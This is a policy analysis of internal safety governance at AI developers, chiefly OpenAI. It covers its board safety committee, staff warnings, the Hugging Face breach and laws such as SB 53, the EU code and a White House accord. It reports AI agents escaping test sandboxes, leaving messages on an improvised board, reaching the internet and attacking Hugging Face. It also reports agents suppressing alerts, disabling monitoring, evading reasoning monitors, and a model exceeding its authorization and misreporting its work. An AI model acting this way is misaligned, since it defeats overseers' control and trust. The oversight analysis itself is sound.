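The Delaware terms list the release of a model as something the committee can halt, but do not list training or testing. The committee oversees safety practices in developing models, and "mitigation measures" could well include a pause in training. Still, if managers disputed an order to stop a training run, the committee would have to rely on this general wording. Not For Private Gain adds that OpenAI has not published the contract behind the committee's power of approval, or explained which decisions it counts as concerning safety and security. The Preparedness Framework does not mention the new powers, so an employee who relied on it would not know that the committee itself can halt a release.

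### Who could enforce the terms

The nonprofit could enforce the terms internally, because it appoints the company's directors and can remove them. But most of the nonprofit's directors also sit on the company's board, so they would largely be disciplining themselves.

The attorneys general are the main outside enforcers. Under Delaware law, the attorney general represents the people a nonprofit exists to benefit, which for OpenAI means all of humanity. The agreements provide for regular meetings with OpenAI's leaders, advance notice of major governance changes and, according to Not For Private Gain, outside experts paid for by the nonprofit. If OpenAI abolished the committee or shut Kolter out of meetings, either office could presumably go to court, though an ordinary employee probably could not.

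A prosecutor would find it much harder to act against a committee that kept its powers and did not use them, because the agreements let the committee halt a release but do not require it to halt any particular one. The prosecutor would have to show that the directors had neglected their duties, probably with evidence that only OpenAI holds.

OpenAI faces no direct penalty for breaking its Preparedness Framework. The company wrote a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026, to satisfy California's SB 53 and the EU's code, and breaching that document can lead to penalties under SB 53. The advocacy groups consider it weaker than the Preparedness Framework. For instance, it omits the promise to stop developing a model that reaches a Critical threshold, so California could not fine OpenAI under SB 53 merely for breaking that promise.

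### How the committee has used its authority

The best public evidence comes from Kolter's testimony in May 2026, during Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman. He said that the committee had twice "sort of formally requested a delay" of a model, that its requests for more data had held up a release on many other occasions, and that management had not pushed back. Kolter has an interest in describing his committee as effective, but he was testifying at a trial. Not For Private Gain points out that nobody has disclosed which models he meant or why the committee wanted them delayed. It is also unclear what OpenAI fixed in the meantime. The fact that managers accepted these requests without argument doesn't show what would happen if the committee gave an order they strongly opposed.

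The large decisions of August and September 2026 came after that testimony. On 7 August OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, then still in development, had a Critical ability to carry out cyberattacks. It promised to slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards. By 18 August it had paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. It kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that Altman publicly defended the slowdown. OpenAI's statements refer only to "we", and it is not public whether the committee ordered the pauses, approved them or was only told about them.

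The committee would also have been well placed to settle whether the pauses met the framework's requirements. Under the framework, OpenAI must halt development of a model with Critical abilities until it has specified the safeguards the model needs. It had specified none, yet it continued some training and testing of Astra under tighter controls. On a strict reading, it should have stopped entirely. OpenAI could answer that it had only a preliminary finding until 1 September, when it confirmed the Critical rating. Not For Private Gain objects that the company was improvising safeguards it had promised to define beforehand. OpenAI, like Anthropic, was interpreting a rule that it also had to follow.

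On 1 September 2026, OpenAI judged in *Path to Astra* that GPT-6 Astra's safeguards were sufficient for release, and it released the model two days later. The evidence was mixed. In OpenAI's tests that tempted models to attack surrounding computer systems instead of doing their assigned task, the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried to attack 56% of the time when run without its usual safeguards, while Astra never did. But OpenAI found that Astra was better at controlling its written reasoning, which the company monitors for signs of trouble, and that it sometimes evaded the monitors when testers told it to.

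Under the framework, Altman or his designate decides whether this remaining risk is acceptable, after a recommendation from the Safety Advisory Group. OpenAI's announcements of the clearance do not include the group's recommendation or mention a review by the board committee, so the public does not know whether either body had doubts.

In late September OpenAI paused training again, this time on its most advanced models. It had just disclosed that AI agents had exceeded their instructions, in some cases by accessing government websites without authorization. The company said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns*). Beaumont attributes the pause to OpenAI as a whole, and the committee's part in it is not public.

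On 28 September OpenAI also announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorization and for telling users what work it had done, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. The model was less likely than its predecessors to give up on a task, and OpenAI had not found the right balance between persistence and restraint.

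This is probably the most encouraging case for the lower layers. Beaumont reports that OpenAI's researchers had raised the concerns, and the company held back a finished product. The problem was the model's behaviour, not a new dangerous ability, so the thresholds alone might not have blocked the release. The committee has extra power for such cases, but a manager explained the decision, and no account attributes it to the committee. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* said that staff may review such judgements with the Safety Advisory Group and that the committee oversees them. That describes the usual process but doesn't establish who decided this case. The timing also calls for some caution, because technology executives were due to meet President Trump the next day to discuss AI.

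Paul Christiano was appointed to the board of OpenAI's nonprofit in September. He led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, founded the nonprofit Alignment Research Center and later evaluated AI models for the US government. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported that he was joining the boards of both the company and the nonprofit. According to the OpenAI Foundation, he joined only the nonprofit's board and its safety committee, and he attends the company's board as an observer without a vote. The agreements required that, by late October 2026, a second director sit only on the nonprofit's board, and Christiano appears to fill that place. The Foundation announced the appointment but did not disclose who proposed him or whether the committee had a say.

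### Whether the committee can learn enough to act

Critics object that the committee depends on the managers it is meant to oversee. When the committee became independent of Altman in 2024, OpenAI described it as "briefed by company leadership" on safety tests before major releases. Its members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit employs anyone to help them oversee the company. Bret Taylor, who chairs the boards of both the nonprofit and the company, testified that the nonprofit is a "grantmaking organization" and that the company is the part of OpenAI that ensures safety. If only people who want to launch a model brief the committee, it may approve the model without hearing about the worst test result.

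The committee has several ways to get information for itself. It can require reports from management, and its chair can sit in on the company's board meetings. The nonprofit has a right to use OpenAI's models and speak to its employees, and the company must provide staff and resources at no cost. Kolter's testimony suggests that the committee can get answers by asking, since managers who want a release approved have a strong reason to hand over missing data. Christiano will probably make it harder to satisfy the committee with a vague answer, because he has run this kind of evaluation himself.

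This is a good reply for releases, because each one gives the committee an occasion to ask questions, but it is much weaker for events inside the company. OpenAI's agents had been communicating on an improvised message board since 12 May, and OpenAI took about a week to realise that its own models had attacked Hugging Face. The chair's right to see what the company's directors see would not have helped if nobody had told the directors. It is not public whether the committee knew of the earlier escapes. OpenAI has said that the committee will oversee the investigation, but that oversight comes after the attack.

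A small staff that answers to the chair would help the committee, as would a rule requiring OpenAI to report any escape from a test environment to it within a day. The agreements already entitle the nonprofit to such staff. They also require the company to publish a report on its mission at least once a year, and the advocacy groups want the first report to disclose when the committee has delayed a model or demanded a correction. A single page could list the problem behind each of the two delays Kolter described, what OpenAI changed and who checked the result.

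## Staff warnings at AI developers and what became of them

Most warnings that staff raise at AI developers never become public. Leaks, lawsuits and company investigations have exposed a few, and some of the best documented come from OpenAI. The four tests for a resolved problem (investigation, correction, verification and an answer to the person who raised it) apply to each publicly known warning.

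### The emails about monitoring

Months before the Hugging Face breach of July 2026, two OpenAI employees emailed top executives to say the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. Executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible to release the models on time. The employees say the company then added no security measures. The New York Times, which saw the messages, published this account in late September, and DT Next reprinted the article.

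Drew Pusateri, an OpenAI spokesperson, told the newspaper that the company takes all such concerns seriously, has internal channels for them and recognises "a need to move faster". In his quoted reply, he neither confirmed nor denied the exchange. The article does not name the executives who answered. Employees told the paper that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and Dane Stuckey, its chief information security officer, made many of the day-to-day security decisions, but that doesn't establish that either man saw the emails.

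Before the breach, the warning failed the first two tests, as the article describes no investigation and the executives declined to order a correction. The employees did get an answer, which would have let them take the matter higher, but the article does not mention whether they tried the Safety Advisory Group or the board's safety committee.

OpenAI's findings later supported much of what they had written. The company already monitored the written reasoning of some models, but not in the tests that led to the breach. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) estimates that the monitoring in place by August would have paged the security team more than a day before the models broke into Hugging Face.

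The attack might still have happened if the executives had listened. The article does not specify what kind of monitoring the employees wanted. People at OpenAI had also seen several signs of trouble without any special monitoring, and the tests continued anyway.

### The signs that staff did see

In late May 2026, an OpenAI team noticed an agent (a model working on a task by itself) using an improvised message board. Agents had begun leaving notes for one another in Artifactory, a software package store that OpenAI had connected to the test environment. The team also saw agents accessing the internet when they were not allowed to.

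The responders who let the test continue on 27 June had also found agents using the message board. A week later the agents overloaded Artifactory and it crashed. Staff took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the weakness the agents had used. Testing resumed on 7 July, and within about a day the agents had found another way onto the internet. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, where they ran code on 41 servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026).

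OpenAI's technical report on the breach adds that the leaders responsible for the July response did not know about the message board or understand its significance. Colleagues had come across it twice by then. Nobody seems to have hidden anything. The May team lacked the authority to act on the information or did not realise that it mattered, and those leaders had never received it.

The July repair met the second test, because somebody ordered a correction, but it failed the third. Staff repaired the storage service, which had visibly broken. They could reasonably have closed the case there if the cause had been an ordinary software fault. But the agents were still looking for a way out, and someone who watched them closely for a day after the restart would probably have seen them find one.

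OpenAI has conceded part of this. Its technical report says that early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", and its blog post from the same day uses the slightly firmer "should". Metz and Stone report in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* that the company had known since late May that its models were using a software vulnerability to get online.

### Whether the corrections worked

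After the breach, OpenAI began to require monitoring of the written reasoning of any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol whenever it trained or tested the model with access to tools. It also promised rules on when staff must escalate a concern, which teams must respond, and who can stop a test or approve restarting it. These changes address the employees' complaint and the confusion of May and June.

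OpenAI then tested the new system by replaying the events of July. In the replay, the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. A replay is an easy test, though, because the engineers already knew what the agents had done. Better evidence came in September, when a model in training exploited a configuration error to reach the internet. The system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

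Other evidence from the autumn is less reassuring. A review of past activity found more cases of unauthorised internet access that OpenAI had missed, although some may have predated the new monitors. In October, OpenAI reported that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and turn off monitoring. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, cites that finding in a lawsuit filed in November (summarised in Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026).

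The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed signs" before the attack and broke its own internal policies. OpenAI responds that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI developer has identified. The state has not yet proved its allegations. The case could make more of the internal messages public, perhaps including the executives' reply to the two employees.

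The employees are not known to have received anything further after that reply. The Times account does not mention anyone contacting them after July to acknowledge that they had been right about the monitoring, or to ask whether the new system covered their concerns.

### The Tumbler Ridge account

In June 2025 OpenAI's automated systems flagged the ChatGPT account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, a teenager in British Columbia, for conversations about gun violence. About a dozen employees debated whether to alert the Canadian authorities, and some wanted to call the police. OpenAI banned the account but did not alert the authorities. In February 2026, according to the authorities, Van Rootselaar killed eight people, most of them at a school in the town of Tumbler Ridge.

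Accounts of who made the decision conflict. The Wall Street Journal first reported the debate. In summarizing its reporting, Fortune (2026) says the group of employees decided against a report, while The Decoder attributes the decision to management. Thirty lawsuits filed in September 2026 allege that the company's investigators found a credible threat and recommended telling the police, but that the public relations and policy team under Chris Lehane overruled them, according to *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026). The plaintiffs make the claim about Lehane's team "on information and belief", a legal phrase for something they believe but cannot yet prove.

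Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, called it "absolutely false" that Lehane had any part in the decision, but did not say who made it. He said that the investigators and the legal department both report to him. He therefore oversees both the people who judge whether a user is dangerous and the lawyers who protect the company, a combination that American health regulators try to avoid for compliance officers.

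OpenAI's rule was to report users to the police if they posed a "credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others", and it concluded that Van Rootselaar's account did not meet that standard. The concern passed the first test, because people looked into it and argued about it. The only correction was to ban the account, but Van Rootselaar opened a second one, which OpenAI says it discovered only after the shooting. Even an effective ban would not have addressed the danger outside ChatGPT.

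The decision looks worse in hindsight than it may have looked in June 2025. Many people describe violence to a chatbot and never hurt anyone, and Kwon cites users' privacy as a reason for caution. Outsiders can't easily judge whether the threshold was reasonable without knowing how many similar accounts OpenAI flagged that year.

Sam Altman apologised to the town in April 2026. OpenAI said it had strengthened its safeguards and ChatGPT's responses to signs of distress. It also said it notifies the police when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others", which is close to the rule it had applied to Van Rootselaar. Staff may now read "imminent" more broadly, but the wording alone doesn't show that OpenAI would report the same account today.

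### Public resignations

David Robinson, who helped draft OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 model launches, resigned from the company. In an essay for The Atlantic in October 2026, he wrote that OpenAI "is failing to achieve the level of care that I believe is needed" (The Indian Express). He wanted AI developers to run more like nuclear plants or airports, where several layers of protection keep one person's mistake from causing a disaster, and he thought culture mattered more than any specific rule (People Matters). OpenAI responded that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down.

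Robinson's view deserves weight because he had watched a dozen launches from the inside. But it is hard to apply the four tests to his essay. He was criticising the habits of a whole company, so there is no single report that an executive accepted or refused, and no particular correction to verify. His complaint and OpenAI's answer could both be true, since a company can hold back one model and still rush the next.

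Mrinank Sharma resigned from Anthropic in February 2026. That month, Barrett (2026) reported in *AI safety shake-up* that several researchers who built safeguards at leading developers had publicly left within a week. In September, Jacob Coxon left Anthropic, warning that the leading companies were "gambling with our lives", according to The Standard's *OpenAI says three staffers fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info*.

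A resignation like these is good evidence that someone who knew the company had lost confidence in it or in the whole industry, but much weaker evidence about a particular hazard. People often leave for several reasons at once, and colleagues who found the risks acceptable stayed and did not publish their views. Some who stayed may also have agreed with the critics but needed the salary or hoped to change things from inside. Departures also weaken follow-up, because the person who raised a problem is often the most likely to notice that a promised correction was never made.

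### The three dismissed researchers

On 1 October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. OpenAI's research leaders wrote in a note that an investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information, and that the decisions "were not about raising safety concerns or speaking out". Financial Express quoted the note in *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*.

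The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* relays a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI suspected the three of passing details of its model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher, partly through disappearing messages. OpenAI's security team asked them to unlock their personal phones. The inquiry reportedly began after a September article about the design of Astra, which was said to make the model's reasoning less visible to people.

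The researchers deny breaking any rules. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR, a nonprofit that investigated the Hugging Face breach. He says OpenAI told him it fired him over how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. He believes the real reason was that he had warned for months that the company was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026).

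Both accounts could be partly true. A company can have a sensible rule against sharing designs and enforce it more readily against people who have become a nuisance. Korbak's posts are consistent with either account. On 11 September he wrote that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did and very happy that he was allowed to say so, and OpenAI dismissed him 20 days later. The best evidence would be how OpenAI treated employees who shared similar details for reasons unrelated to safety, but only OpenAI could supply it.

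The effect on other staff depends less on the motive, because an employee who doesn't know which conversation with METR was forbidden may well avoid all of them. The researchers raised this fear in a letter to several of OpenAI's oversight bodies, including the board's Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI published a reply from its research leaders, who stood by the dismissals. They agreed that keeping models easy to monitor would take a commitment from the whole industry, and said that contracts with outside safety assessors were nearly final. It would have been better for the committee to reply, since the dispute was with management. None of this settles whether Korbak's original warning was correct.

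### Warnings that never reach the press

These cases are a poor guide to how often AI developers fix problems, because a warning that leads to a prompt fix rarely becomes news. Suppose newspapers report three ignored warnings at each of two developers. The first received 200 well-founded warnings that year and fixed 190 of the problems. The second received 20 and fixed 10. Each left ten problems unfixed and got the same bad press, but the first fixed 95% of its problems and the second fixed 50%.

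Ignored warnings also tend to stay out of the public record when luck prevents an accident. The press reported the emails about monitoring after the models attacked another company. Without the July attack, the executives' reply would probably have stayed in two people's inboxes.

Some successful corrections become public, often because the company has a reason to publicise them, as with the decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra. In July, OpenAI also said it had taken an unreleased model away from its own staff to add safeguards. On Zvi Mowshowitz's blog, thezvi, an OpenAI employee calls it a good sign that the company withdrew a "well loved system" even though this set back its own progress. Mowshowitz was also glad, but thought it was bad that such a decision counted as good news.

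In September, Patrick Wardle, a security researcher at the Objective-See Foundation, and his team told OpenAI about a bug that could expose a user's entire chat history on a compromised device. The report stalled in the official reporting programme until Wardle contacted Stuckey and friends at the company, who responded and got it to the right engineers. OpenAI fixed the bug and mentioned it in its release notes without details, but someone without friends at the company might still be waiting for a fix.

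Better figures would help more than further anecdotes. According to California's complaint, OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. That number is useful because it includes events that never made the news. It would be more useful if OpenAI also disclosed how many of those events staff had warned about, and how many led to a correction that somebody checked.

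## What laws and the White House accord require inside AI companies

Until recently, AI developers could mostly decide for themselves what to do with a safety warning from staff. California and the European Union now set some minimum rules, and in September 2026 six companies signed an accord at the White House that goes further in some respects. Neither the laws nor the accord requires a company to give a named officer the power to order a correction.

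| Instrument | What must exist inside the company | Duty to correct problems | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | An anonymous reporting channel and a published account of governance practices | None for individual reports | The attorney general, and employees through lawsuits |
| EU code of practice | Clear responsibilities for the board, executives, operational teams and any auditors | The company must bring a model's risks to an acceptable level before going ahead | The European Commission's AI Office, under the AI Act |
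| White House accord | An internal team and a board committee that ensure problems are fixed | Yes, for any issue identified | Nobody |

### California's reporting channel

SB 53 took effect in January 2026. The law, reproduced in full in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier developer as a company that trains a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. The heaviest duties apply to large frontier developers, which have revenues above $500 million a year.

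Each large developer must run an anonymous reporting channel for "covered employees", who are those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, such as a model causing deaths after its developer loses control of it. Someone who tests whether models can help make biological weapons clearly qualifies. An engineer who maintains a software store and sees AI agents leaving messages in it may not, although they could be the first to notice a problem. Contractors don't qualify, because legislators removed them in a late change listed in an analysis by the California Legislature.

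Employees can use the channel to report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, meaning the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. They can also report breaches of SB 53's transparency rules, including a company's failure to follow its own published framework. In both cases, they need only believe in good faith that the danger or breach exists.

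The 50-person threshold excludes attacks like the one in Tumbler Ridge, which killed eight people. Under SB 53, the OpenAI staff who wanted to call the police would have been entitled to use the channel only if they also believed that the company had broken its framework or another of the law's rules.

Under SB 53, the company must give anyone who makes a report monthly updates on the status of its investigation and what it has done in response. Anthropic's framework doesn't require anyone to tell the person who reported a concern what happened, so SB 53 adds that duty for covered employees. If the two OpenAI employees who emailed executives about monitoring had had such a channel, the company would have owed them monthly updates rather than a single reply.

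The company must also share the reports and its responses with officers and directors at least once a quarter. This could matter more than the monthly updates, because the executives who told those employees that testing had to move quickly could not have kept a qualifying report from the directors for more than about three months.

If a covered employee accuses an officer or director of wrongdoing, the company does not have to share the report with the accused person. However, the exception does not forbid the company from sharing it or stop the accused person from running the investigation. A company that wants a fair process has to add its own rule, as Anthropic partly did by sending complaints about its Responsible Scaling Officer to a director.

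### Whether SB 53 compels a correction

A company can meet every duty that the channel creates without fixing the problem a tester reports. For example, a tester might report in March that a filter meant to block questions about biological weapons fails one time in five. The company could reply in April that it is investigating, then tell the tester in May that it has confirmed the failure and decided to change nothing. The directors would read the whole exchange in June.

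SB 53 firmly requires only one of the four tests for a resolved problem, an answer to the person who reported it. The law assumes that the company will investigate but sets no standard or deadline, and it leaves correction and verification to the company. It protects an employee who reports to a colleague with authority to "investigate, discover, or correct" a problem, but it doesn't require the company to give anyone that authority.

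A duty to correct can still arise from the company's own promises. A large developer must publish a framework covering ten topics, including how it approaches "instituting internal governance practices" to make sure the rest is carried out. The legislature did not prescribe an officer or a committee, but it required companies to comply with whatever they publish or face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. If a framework promises that a risk officer must approve every release, a chief executive who releases a model without that approval puts the company in breach of state law. If the framework promises to repair any failed filter within a week, the company in the example has broken the law by not repairing the filter.

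This arrangement gives companies a reason to promise little. A framework under which "senior leaders consider the risks" is much harder to breach than one that gives a named officer a veto. A company can also weaken a promise later, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The $1 million fine is small, amounting to less than half an hour's revenue for a company that takes in $20 billion a year.

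Earlier versions of the bill were stronger. The maximum penalty was once $10 million. An analysis by the California State Assembly also describes a requirement that, starting in 2030, outside auditors check each year whether developers follow their own safety rules. The enacted law does not require these audits.

Only the attorney general can seek the fines, which do not apply when a company runs its reporting channel badly. An employee can sue over that and may recover legal fees, but someone who reported anonymously will often be reluctant to sue. From January 2027, the attorney general must publish an annual summary of the employee reports the office has reviewed. The summary will probably include little about reports that stayed within a company's own channel.

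### Protection from retaliation

SB 53's ban on retaliation applies to every frontier developer, including those below the revenue threshold. It protects covered employees who have reasonable cause to believe they are reporting a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law. It covers reports to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager above them or a covered colleague with authority to deal with the problem, but not reports to journalists or outside researchers.

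Tomek Korbak, one of the three researchers OpenAI dismissed, had warned managers about monitoring. If he was a covered employee and his warnings met the law's threshold, he would first have to show that they contributed to his dismissal. OpenAI would then have to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed him anyway. The law would probably not protect his communications with METR, which he says OpenAI gave as the reason for his dismissal, because METR is not a public authority.

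A court can also grant temporary relief while such a case continues, and it must consider whether the company's conduct would make other employees afraid to speak up. The relief could perhaps include giving the employee their job back, but it would not necessarily address the hazard they reported. Employees who are not covered keep their rights under California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of legal violations.

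New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 after agreeing amendments with the legislature, is due to take effect in January 2027. As amended, it resembles SB 53. Large developers must publish a safety framework and report serious incidents within 72 hours, compared with California's usual 15 days. The Act creates an oversight office in the state's financial regulator, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. It mainly adds to California's approach by changing what companies tell the government, and these additions do little to strengthen anyone inside the company.

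### The EU's division of responsibility

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce severe risks. They can use a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed the code, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* Meta refused because it thought the code went beyond the Act, according to ITPro's *The second enforcement deadline for the EU AI Act is approaching*. Meta must still comply with the Act.

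The code's safety and security chapter names four responsibilities. A board committee or another independent body handles oversight. The executives who run research and products own the risks. An executive risk officer who runs neither research nor products handles support and monitoring. Someone like a head of internal audit provides assurance, which means telling the board whether the whole system is adequate.

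If the filter in the earlier example failed at a company organised this way, the head of research would be responsible for getting it repaired. The risk officer should notice if the repair was late, and the auditor should tell the board if late repairs were common. This structure gives neither the power to order the head of research to act. The board could give that order, but only because boards can generally instruct executives.

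The European Commission presumes that a company using this structure has allocated responsibility properly. Even companies that have signed may choose a different structure, however, if the responsibilities are clear and suit the company's size and the risks. Anthropic could therefore try to defend having one person serve as both chief science officer and Responsible Scaling Officer, although it would lose the presumption.

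The code is firmer on resources, requiring a signatory's management bodies to oversee whether the people with these responsibilities get the resources they need. A risk officer who can't get computers for a test can report this to the board as a failure to meet the code, which puts the officer in a stronger position than asking a research manager for a favour.

The code's rules on staff reports are less strict. Companies must promote a "healthy risk culture", and the code gives examples: staff use the reporting channels, the company acts on reports appropriately, and nobody suffers for giving safety information to the authorities. Because these are examples, a company could probably miss one and still comply. The code has no requirement as definite as California's monthly update.

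It requires much more when the problem is a dangerous model. A signatory may develop, sell or use a model only after determining that the model's risks are acceptable. If they are not, the company must add safeguards and reassess the model before proceeding, and withhold or recall it where necessary. This is a real duty to fix the problem, but the company judges the risks by criteria it wrote itself.

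Two other rules make it harder to record a problem and then forget it. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) requires a company to review its framework at least every 12 months once its model is on the market, listing any breaches and the reasons for them. If the breaches suggest that more will follow, the review must include a plan to fix the problems. After a serious incident, the company must update the AI Office at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and then send a final report within 60 days. A manager could still declare the incident resolved too early, but would have to tell a regulator what caused it and how the company responded.

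### Enforcement in Europe since August 2026

The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. It can demand information, test a model, require safeguards and ask a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model (European Commission, 2026). WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A company with turnover of €20 billion could therefore be fined up to €600 million, far more than under California's law.

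In the EU, therefore, a regulator holds the power to compel remediation. That can still help an internal safety officer, who can warn colleagues that the AI Office may order a fix if they don't make it themselves. Staff can also go to the AI Office directly. The experts who led the drafting of the code's safety chapter asked in 2025 for a dedicated whistleblower channel, and the office has since opened one, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

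So far, the AI Office has mostly asked questions. It prefers to begin with technical discussions and use its formal powers where those are not enough. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that some of them covered security, outside testing and the monitoring of models after release.

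On 6 November the Commission sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's escapes from test environments. It asked how many incidents there had been, which models had caused them and how the companies had corrected their practices. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for digital policy, said that the Commission still lacked a complete picture and sometimes learned of incidents from the press (Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*). Reporting duties can do little about incidents that a company hasn't noticed, and Virkkunen added that companies sometimes seemed not to know what their own agents were doing.

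The European Commission could open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic in December 2026 or January 2027, according to Bloomberg's sources, cited in Newsit's *Η Κομισιόν βάζει στο «στόχαστρο» OpenAI και Anthropic για κυβερνοεπιθέσεις*. The Commission confirms only that it has sent requests and is assessing the answers.

The AI Act also may not cover these incidents, because it generally exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic* reports that specialists consider the Act inapplicable for this reason, while a Commission official argues that it can apply when a model escapes a test and affects the EU market. If the specialists are right, the EU could not use its strongest powers at the stage of development when the Hugging Face attack happened. The official's reading seems more sensible as policy, since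 an attack does the same damage whether or not the model is on sale.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Trump now prefers the term "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence". According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, Amodei signed for Anthropic, Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta and Sundar Pichai for Google. The sixth executive was Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia.

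The accord describes four layers of control. Companies monitor their models' abilities and behaviour during training and deployment, and ensure that the models do not hack other systems in unintended ways. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and "that any issues are remediated" (*White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, The Western Journal, 2026). An independent outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and must also ensure that the company fixes what they find.

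As written, this goes further than SB 53 or the EU code, because it covers any issue identified and makes particular people responsible for getting it fixed. In the case of the warnings at OpenAI, an internal team of this kind would have had to check whether the company was properly monitoring its newest models in testing, and make sure somebody fixed the gap. If executives had refused because a release was due, the board committee would have had its own duty to step in.

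It is less clear how the internal team would make executives comply. Companies promise to "empower" it, which could mean that it can stop a test or only that it can send a memo. The accord also leaves the companies to decide what counts as an independent committee. It sets no standards for the auditors and doesn't specify who will choose them, as NDTV Profit's *Trump, Tech Leaders Sign AI Agreement, List Four Steps On Frontier Responsibilities* (2026) points out. Kumari's *US AI accord* notes that the accord doesn't provide for a common government-appointed auditor or a single testing method.

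The accord carries no penalty for companies that ignore it. Trump called it "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves. House Speaker Mike Johnson described it as a statement of principles. The text leaves open whether the measures will later become law. Zuckerberg welcomed the commitment to several layers of audits as a significant step.

SB 53 may unintentionally give the accord a little legal force. The law bars frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about how they manage catastrophic risk, so a large developer that falsely announced it had set up the accord's internal team could face a fine in California. A large developer that never set up the team and said nothing about it probably would not.

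Evidence that companies are carrying out the accord is limited. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, and according to a summary published with The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), Trump plans a ten-person board to oversee AI safety. Anthropic's October share filing revealed a board committee on safety and risk, and OpenAI's research leaders wrote that month that contracts with outside safety assessors were nearly final. Both measures fit the accord, but either company may have planned its measure before the meeting. OpenAI's board committee on safety dates from 2024.

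A more useful sign would be a company announcing who leads the internal team, whether that person can halt a training run, and how many of the problems the team found remain unresolved.

### Decision-makers at Google, Meta and xAI

Google, Meta and xAI had described some of their internal decision-making before they signed the accord. Their 2025 frameworks rely on councils, leadership teams and risk owners, and none gives one officer a role as broad as that of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer.

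The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* sent plans for dealing with a dangerous new ability to corporate councils, such as the Google DeepMind AGI Safety Council, for review and approval. A council can be harder to pressure than an individual, and its members can bring different expertise. But a council also makes it harder for employees to know which member to approach and for outsiders to learn who was responsible for a bad approval.

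Under Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* (2025), a leadership team reviews the risks that remain after testing. It can approve a release, ask for more tests or require further safeguards. On paper, its authority to require safeguards is clearer than that of most safety officers, but a company's leaders usually also want the product to come out on time.

xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025) planned to assign risk owners to particular dangers, such as weapons or loss of control. This is close to the line officer described earlier, and to the EU code's idea of ownership. It gives each danger somebody to worry about it, but a risk owner who reports to the person setting the launch date needs someone else to appeal to. The accord's board committee could fill that role at xAI if its members were truly independent of Musk.

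### Proposals in Congress

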